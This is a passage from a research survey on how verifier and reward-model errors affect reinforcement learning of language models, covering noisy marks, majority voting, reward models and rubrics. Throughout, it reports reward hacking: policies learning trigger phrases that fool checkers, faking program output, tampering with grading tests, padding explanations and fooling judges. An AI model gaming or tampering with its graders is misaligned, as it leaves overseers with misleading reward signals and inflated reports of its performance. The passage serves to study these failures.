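The gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong attempts is J/σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this gap and uses it to work out how training proceeds. If J is positive, the algorithm makes correct attempts more likely. If J is zero, the expected advantages are equal and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, the algorithm makes wrong attempts more likely until they dominate.

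With a perfect verifier and a solve rate of 25%, correct attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. The values are +1.61 and −0.54 with the rule from the table, and +0.76 and −0.25 with the language model as verifier. The language model's marks therefore push the policy in the right direction 44% as strongly as perfect marks do.

Random errors should therefore slow a policy's training without changing its final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. The prediction changes if the developer adds a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then settles where the effects of the marks and the penalty balance, so a weaker signal leaves the policy with a lower final accuracy.

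To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped some of the marks at random. They ran each condition five times. Before training, the model scored 12.8%.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
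| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The boundary at J = 0 is sharp. A J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability, though part of that loss may have come from the training software, which also gave a zero to any attempt that ran past the length limit. The results are weaker evidence that noise only slows training, because the noisier runs were still behind when the experiment ended after 1,410 steps.

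*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more computation closes the gap. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on grade-school maths with noisy marks and raised the number of attempts per problem. The gap remained, and each increase in computation helped less than the one before. Endless training might close it, but a developer with a fixed budget would get a worse model.

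The two experiments also differ on which error is worse. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues found wrong acceptances more harmful, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with wrong rejections. The formula may explain the difference. At a given J, the signal J/σ is stronger when σ is small, which happens when nearly all marks are the same. When most attempts fail, a strict verifier gives the stronger signal because it produces mostly zeros, so each rare pass has a larger effect. When most attempts succeed, a lenient verifier does, because its failures are rare. For the two verifiers in the table with a J of 0.3, the stronger signal switches from the strict one to the lenient one at a solve rate of one half. The programming policy solved far fewer problems than that, while grade-school maths is much easier for Qwen models. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation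 directly.

### How much random error a policy tolerates

The best-known result on how much verifier error training can tolerate is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and inverted the marks on a random 40% of the questions, passing every wrong attempt and failing every correct one. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct marks. This fits the theory, since J was still positive, at 0.2. When they inverted the marks on half of the questions, J was zero and training failed.

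However, most of that climb did not need correct marks. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the policy kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space before stating an answer. Since marks that ignore the answer can bring this model to 70%, the 72% it reached with the marks inverted on 40% of questions is weak evidence that it was learning from the correct marks.

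Other models tolerate less. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of the questions inverted, even though J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

How errors are spread across a group also matters. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the marks of single attempts has little effect on the final result, so they flipped whole questions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for programming. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the run without noise, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. J was higher in the condition that did worse, so it does not explain the difference. Plesner and colleagues compared each run's best score, which hides any later decline, and they say they are not claiming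 a universal threshold for tolerable noise.

A wrong answer key is a different kind of error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Earlier work had found that training on "100% incorrect" keys lowered performance by only about 5%. In a study that Bridgewater (2026) describes, Zhu and Kang re-examined such data and found that many of the supposedly wrong keys were right. With keys that really were wrong, accuracy was more than 9% lower than with correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report losses across five maths tests of 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all were.

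Even a loss of 9.8 points is smaller than the theory suggests. A key that is always wrong never rewards a correct answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one, so J is negative and the policy's accuracy should fall towards zero. One likely reason it doesn't is that each wrong answer belongs to one problem, so memorising it does not teach a method that fails elsewhere. The starting model also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong, while Llama models scored well in training but did worse on new problems.

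### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that J stays constant as the policy changes. But a real verifier's errors usually follow some pattern in the attempts, and training can make that pattern more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the true answer. They built faulty checkers, trained two models on the checkers' marks, and measured true accuracy, which started at around 20% for both.

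| Checker's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any attempt containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any attempt naming a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

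Random errors lowered Qwen's score by only a few points, even when the checker passed half of all wrong answers. The fault in the last row left both models almost unable to add. The two word-based faults have the same form, but their results differ because each word came with different behavior. The policy opened with the polite word and then did the sum properly. It included the programming language's name by writing something that looked like a program, and then made up the program's output.

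Egashira and colleagues express this difference as a number, the conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the attempts containing the trigger. A positive value means that those attempts are better than average, and a negative value means that they are worse. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that passed any attempt containing the phrase. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the untrained model already used the phrase:

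- If the phrase was common and went with bad attempts, accuracy collapsed.
- If it went with good attempts, accuracy rose and then stalled, because the policy came to use the phrase everywhere and passed whether or not its answer was right.
- If it was rare and went with bad attempts, it died out and training was nearly normal.

Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's attempts, and accuracy ended at 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy ended at 89%.

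At the start of training, the checker that led to 2% accuracy passed every correct answer and at most about 16% of wrong ones. Its J was therefore roughly 0.85, well above the 0.50 of the language model on MATH-500. As the phrase spread, the checker passed more and more wrong answers and its J fell. J also fell for the checker that passed answers close to the true value. By about step 50 that checker was passing nearly everything, so the answers in each group got identical marks and the policy stopped learning.

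Wrong rejections are usually less dangerous, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, the checker failed every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to do the math in Chinese and then improved almost as usual, while OLMo found a way to fool the program that detected the language. Training slowed in both cases but did not collapse.

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's error only if it sometimes triggers that error by chance. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the name of the programming language during training, so the fault that ruined the base models did not harm it. But earlier training can make a policy more likely to trigger an error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could tamper with the tests used to grade them. Six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such tampering.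 Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six were tampering with the tests, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their performance only stalled.

### Why accuracy before training predicts poorly

A developer normally tests verifiers on a fixed set of answers and prefers the one with fewer errors. Egashira and colleagues found a case where this choice would have been wrong. One verifier passed answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another passed such answers only when they erred in one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. But it led to worse results, probably because its errors consistently pushed the policy to overestimate or to underestimate.

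Natural verifiers show the same weak link between accuracy and training results. According to Gupta and Joshi, one trained verifier classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a model verifier beat rules on a fixed test set but led to a worse policy, because the policy learned to fool it. With a third model verifier, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Accuracy is still a rough guide to whether a verifier will help. In one comparison, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the policy worse than it started, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it.

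Some verifiers make many errors in an audit but do little harm to training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred generated tests per task. The original tests passed many more wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks the two versions of the model scored only 0.20 points apart, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training.

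Close inspection confirmed that about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were wrong. The untrained model had already been writing the same faulty programs. They contained ordinary mistakes that the tests for one task missed. Such a mistake is unlikely to pass the tests for other tasks, which is probably why training did not spread it. Zhang used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a longer run might find a trick that works on more tasks.

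A test that measures rankings and the direction of errors may predict more than an error rate does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained four-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program could determine exactly which features of a request had decided the result, so the researchers always knew the true quality of an explanation. They then trained with deliberately flawed scores.

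One flawed score measured only whether the features listed in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so listing extra features never lowered it. After 150 steps, the policy averaged 0.94 on this score, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with exact scores would have raised the true score to 0.87. One late explanation listed eight features when three had determined the decision.

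Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each flawed score on prepared explanations, measuring how often it rated the worse of two explanations higher and whether it was too generous or too harsh on average. Together with a short trial run, this test predicted the kind of trouble that followed. When scores were generous and ranked explanations badly, the policy learned to pad. Harsh scores mostly weakened the signal, and scores that were wrong in level but right in ranking did no measurable harm. A language model used as the verifier was in this last group, and the policy trained with it reached 0.865. The test did not predict how much damage there would be. The loss from padding was 0.22 in the first set of runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones, and the researchers could not find out why.

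### Marks from the model's own majority vote

Some developers work without an answer key and pass every attempt that agrees with the policy's most common answer. At first, this can mark most attempts correctly even when the most common answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the pass/fail marks were. Wrong attempts tend to differ from each other, so even when the most common answer is wrong, most wrong attempts don't match it and are correctly failed.

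Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most of the marks are correct. Suppose three of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other six are wrong in six different ways. The shared wrong answer wins the vote. Six of the ten marks are correct, but the vote passes a third of the wrong attempts and fails the only correct one, so J for this problem is −0.33. Training on these marks will make the shared wrong answer more common.

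The overall result depends on how often the majority is right and how long training lasts. In one study, the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of 2024 AIME problems. Even so, training on a small set of problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 12.9% to 40.2%. In one comparison on larger training sets, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable setups. In one run, the share of marks that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

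The early gains are also narrower than they look. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on majority votes brought Qwen2.5-7B to 69.4% on MATH-500, less than training on correct marks did, and helped little with logic problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods fail to transfer to Llama or OLMo. Average scores can also hide losses. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite for three models, training on majority votes made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for the policy and 0.7% newly solvable, while first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

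A modest amount of outside checking fixes most of this. In one experiment, the majority answer counted only if the system could turn it into a formal statement and prove it in Lean. Across nine tests, this worked about as well as a full answer key: one model averaged 35.4 with the Lean check and 35.6 with the answer key. In another experiment, people supplied correct answers for 20% of the problems. That prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

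Even a poor outside check can be useful if its influence is limited. One verifier's approvals were correct 25% to 39% of the time. Using it to give some votes more weight produced better results than plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using it to discard answers outright made the results worse.

### What the remedies achieve

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, a formula can correct the marks:

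corrected mark = (mark − FPR) / J

This correction has the same form as the one for a measured pass rate. With the language model from MATH-500, a pass becomes 1.32 and a fail becomes −0.67, so that correct attempts average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO's rescaling would undo the correction, so it has to be applied afterwards. It then has much the same effect as larger training steps, as Egashira and colleagues observe of one such method. It restores the average strength of the signal but adds no information, and it magnifies the noise when J is small.

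Correcting for verifier errors during training has produced modest gains with real verifiers. Cai and colleagues' method needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which they estimated by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. With a rule that failed correct answers in certain formats, accuracy was 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it. With ordinary verifiers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) estimates both error rates from a labelled sample, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics. Neither method has been tested on errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and Zhu and Kang found that Cai and colleagues' method failed on their incorrect answer keys even when they gave it the true error rates.

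A second verifier's judgment can also determine the grade. In one system, a small model can overrule a rule-based verifier's rejections, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The system's developers did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepts, which is the error a policy is most likely to exploit.

Developers can also retrain a model verifier on the answers that fooled it. In one experiment, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it. A new search still found answers that the retrained verifiers wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

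Correcting the faulty tests or answer keys has worked well where possible. Before training, Zhang ran 16 programs per task through the original tests and the larger set. This predicted fairly accurately which tasks would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the undeserved reward. For Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, only rechecking the keys helped.

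Occasional use of a trusted checker can rescue a training run, but how often it is needed depends on the fault. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten was enough to get past the stalls, but preventing the collapse took one step in two. The policy usually kept producing the trigger but also learned to do the sum correctly. Once every attempt contained the trigger, the faulty checker passed them all, so only the perfect checker's marks still affected training.

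This evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few use models above 32 billion parameters, and most use mathematics. Qwen is also the family that random marks and wrong answer keys harm least, and it may have seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. Figures such as the 40% of inverted questions therefore probably overstate how much error other models would tolerate.

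Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. None trained agents on long tasks, where a model has more chances to interfere with its own grading. Thirteen leading models, tested on such tasks without further training, exploited the grading in up to 22.3% of attempts. Tightening the graders cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the models completed.

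## Reward models and rubrics where there is no answer key

Some texts, such as a letter of apology, have no answer key, but people can still say which of two drafts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a reward. People compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Developers ask for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people usually find comparisons easier and make them more reliably, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes.

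### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-word probabilities. Developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

If the reward model gives text A a score of 1.5 and text B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Training widens the gap slightly if the rater chooses A. It narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly if the rater chooses B, because the formula gave that choice a lower probability. Over many raters, the gap settles where the prediction matches the share who chose A. If 80% chose A, that gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

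The scores also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C, then A leads C by 2 points and should win 88% of the time.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score wouldn't change any prediction. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the text to others written for the same request, but not that it is good enough to use.

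### What the score leaves out

A rater comparing two texts may choose one because it is more accurate, shorter or kinder, but the label records only the choice. The reward model has to infer the reason from patterns across many pairs. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, it may learn to reward length.

The score also combines the preferences of people who want different things. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between raters on a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, compared with 50% for random choices. If that figure holds for any two raters, even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater at most about 76% of the time.

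Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose 60 of 100 users find reply A slightly better than reply B, while the other 40 find it much worse. A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although switching from B to A would do more harm than good overall. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that fitting one score to comparisons from people who disagree amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat others.

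Their own reward model gives each text a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The scores split into more clusters when human annotators disagreed more, so some of the lost information is recoverable. But training a policy still requires a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine the clusters.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models predict individual tastes. They built 2,830 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair were of high general quality, but only one met the particular user's needs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose that answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The models did not see the user's history, so the result mostly reflects how much individual wishes overlap with common ones. People also rated the answers that did not meet the user's needs slightly lower on general quality,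 which may have helped the models.

### How much a comparison is worth

One comparison gives at most one bit of information, and usually much less about what most people prefer. If every pair split raters about 76 to 24, as the 63% agreement figure would imply, a single choice would give only about 0.2 bits about which text the majority favours. Developers therefore need many comparisons, and in fields such as medicine each one may take an expert's time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing.

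Choosing which pairs to ask about can make each answer more valuable. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of training a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The conventional method collected all its choices on texts from the original model, fitted a reward model to them, and only then trained the policy. The new method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, and picked each pair in three steps:

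1. The policy writes sixteen responses to a prompt.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict how likely a rater is to choose one response over another.
3. The rater receives the pair on which those predictions vary most.

One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater choosing between the first two would have little reason to prefer either, so the choice would reveal almost nothing about the rater's preferences.

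Selecting pairs by how much the predictions vary avoids such pairs. If all hundred networks predict 50%, the choice cannot show which of them is right. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the choice gives about 0.53 bits of information on which half is right.

In experiments by Asghari and colleagues, the new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the conventional one achieved with 200,000, a tenfold reduction. They fitted curves to the results and projected that a million choices would match a billion conventional ones, a thousandfold reduction. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so that projection lies far outside the measured range and depends on both curves keeping their shape.

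A larger reward model trained on real human choices, rather than people, made the choices in these experiments, and the same model judged the final policies. If a policy learned to exploit a weakness in this simulator, that would count as an improvement in the results. The simulator also represents one fixed set of preferences, whereas real raters differ. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, which also includes the benefit of continual updates and a change to the training algorithm. The method also uses more computation to save labels, since the policy writes sixteen responses for each question put to a rater.

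Another way to make do with few human labels is to train a small classifier to copy the raters. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes one that learned from 500 human labels and a language model's internal activations, then labelled many more pairs. Training on its labels worked about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 of the original human labels. The classifier could learn from so few labels because the activations already contained much of the information it needed.

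### Testing reward models

The obvious test of a reward model is how often it prefers the better text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five areas, the reward model scores four responses and gets credit only if the one right response scores highest, so guessing earns 25%. The ties area uses requests with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the right ones.

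These benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each problem from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of their choices at 0.87.

The benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one policy with 17 different reward models, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 improved the policy by about the same amount. Some of the highest-scoring ones often failed to improve it at all. These models came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, or were trained on different kinds of prompts.

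In best-of-N, a reward model ranks a few finished texts from a fixed generator, which is almost what the benchmark tests. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores and may soon write texts unlike any in the benchmark. The size of the score differences also matters in reinforcement learning, while benchmark accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every text correctly but scores them all nearly the same gives the policy little to learn from. Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should apply the training recipe of a top reward model to a model related to the policy, instead of using the top reward model itself.

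Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialised model with eight billion parameters, has the highest score in their published results, at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Skywork's model scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. The general-purpose models in that comparison date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a score of 96.0% on RM-Bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, for a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs.

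Reward models for AI agents are closer to the minimum accuracy needed for training. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, at 89.7%. *OSReward* gives about 90% as the usual minimum.

### Overoptimization

Even an accurate reward model becomes a worse guide as a policy is optimised for its scores. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022, and their curves are still the standard description of it. Asking people about every version of a policy would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of texts, then optimised texts for a proxy score and tracked the gold score.

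They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of outputs had moved from the original model's. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and d is its square root. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, R rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/2β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.90 for the best of 10 attempts, 1.25 for the best of 1,400, and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. The last 58,600 attempts would thus make the chosen text worse, although its proxy score would keep rising.

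Gao and colleagues explain the curves with two effects, one of which is noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, choosing the highest score favours texts with lucky errors as well as good texts. If quality and error vary equally, on average only half of a text's lead in score reflects higher quality. The gains are therefore smaller than they look, but such noise can't make quality fall.

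They attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores for length after extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score suffered less under heavy optimisation. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should also help, because they cover the texts the policy now writes. By their formula, dividing the training into k rounds with a new reward model each time would add β d ln k to the final gold score.

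Later work shows that the problem persists without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods with continual updates improved a policy for a while and then made it much worse. They prevented the decline by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat whatever it has written.

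Researchers have also refined how they detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and a stronger judge grade the policy every 20 steps. The warning sign is a gap between the two judges' scores that widens during training, since a judge that is always too generous would produce a constant gap.

This method fails if the stronger judge shares the weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the training judge reasoned before it scored. The policy learned to write texts that fooled the gold judge too, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate a reward model, which the models of 2022 could not.

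### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric makes some of the reasons behind a score explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual procedure. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. A judge marks every criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and a program combines the marks:

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

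They used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion (telling the person to call an ambulance), two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The weights add up to 3.6. A reply that meets every criterion except the essential one earns 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. A reply that tells the person to call an ambulance, meets one important criterion and avoids the pitfall also earns 0.72. Ten yes-or-no marks can carry up to ten bits of information, compared with one for a single pass-or-fail mark, but the policy receives only their weighted sum, which does not show which criteria the reply missed.

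In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than adding up the marks. Compared with training on a judge's grade without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions.

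A smaller experiment helps separate what the rubric contributed from what the reference answer did. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts in several ways and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
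| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Much of the gain came from the knowledge in the reference answers, which experts or stronger models had written. Rubrics written by a model with that knowledge worked as well as those written by people.

The HealthBench gains may be somewhat inflated because the main experiments used the same judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, for both training and the final test. A policy could therefore have scored well by learning what that judge rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA is more trustworthy because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

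### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

A checklist is a rubric of yes/no questions about one request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 user requests. A language model read several responses of varying quality to each request, then listed the ways a response could fail. A judge scored every item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 readings, and small programs checked items such as a required keyword. Pairs of responses with clearly different scores then served as training data for DPO.

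On the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the checklist judge was less accurate than a leading reward model, an earlier Skywork model. It scored 81% against 90% on difficult chat, 71% against 93% on safety, and 89% against 98% on reasoning. Yet it trained the better policy on three of five tests:

| Training signal | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
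|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, measure general chat. Training with the checklist judge gave better results on the instruction tests. Training with Skywork's model gave slightly better results on Arena-Hard and much better results on AlpacaEval, so the checklist judge was not better for training in general.

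The comparison using the same judge is more informative. That judge made the policy worse on all five tests without a checklist and improved it on all five with one. The programs explain only part of this difference, because the checklist without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench. The benchmark's accuracy figures also cover safety and reasoning, which matter little for training a model to follow instructions. That may be why the less accurate judge could do better here.

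### Wrong marks and wrong criteria

There are two ways a policy can earn rubric reward without improving. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric has the wrong criteria. A better judge can fix only the first problem.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. They compared both judges with a reference panel of three leading models. On medical answers Qwen gave before this training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of marks and the strong judge on 8%.

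Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Training under the weak judge made its errors more common, as happens with exploitable errors in checkers that have an answer key.

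The wrong credits were of three kinds, about equally common. The judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, assumed something the response never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) also reports high scores for criteria whose required content is missing, and calls them "vacuous credit". The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same types.

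The policy's own probabilities can show when a weak judge has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. Training at first raises this likelihood, which in all four runs peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel.

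Using a strong judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. The researchers asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

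The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

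The panel's preferences without a rubric can also be wrong, since all three models might share a blind spot. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training condition only once. But such judges usually favour longer answers, which would have helped the trained policy. The strong judge still helped somewhat, since overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak one.

Another medical study suggests that adding up the marks is part of the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on a rubric met more and more of its criteria, but its answers became less appropriate than they had been before training, according to physicians' criteria not used in the training. One answer recommended calling 911 only after 2,165 characters of other advice. Making answers shorter recovered almost none of the loss, so length was not the main cause. A third of the loss was recovered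 by grouping the same criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. Under such a rule, a reply about chest pain that failed to recommend an ambulance could not earn points for meeting easier criteria in the same group.

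## Classifiers that filter content and training data

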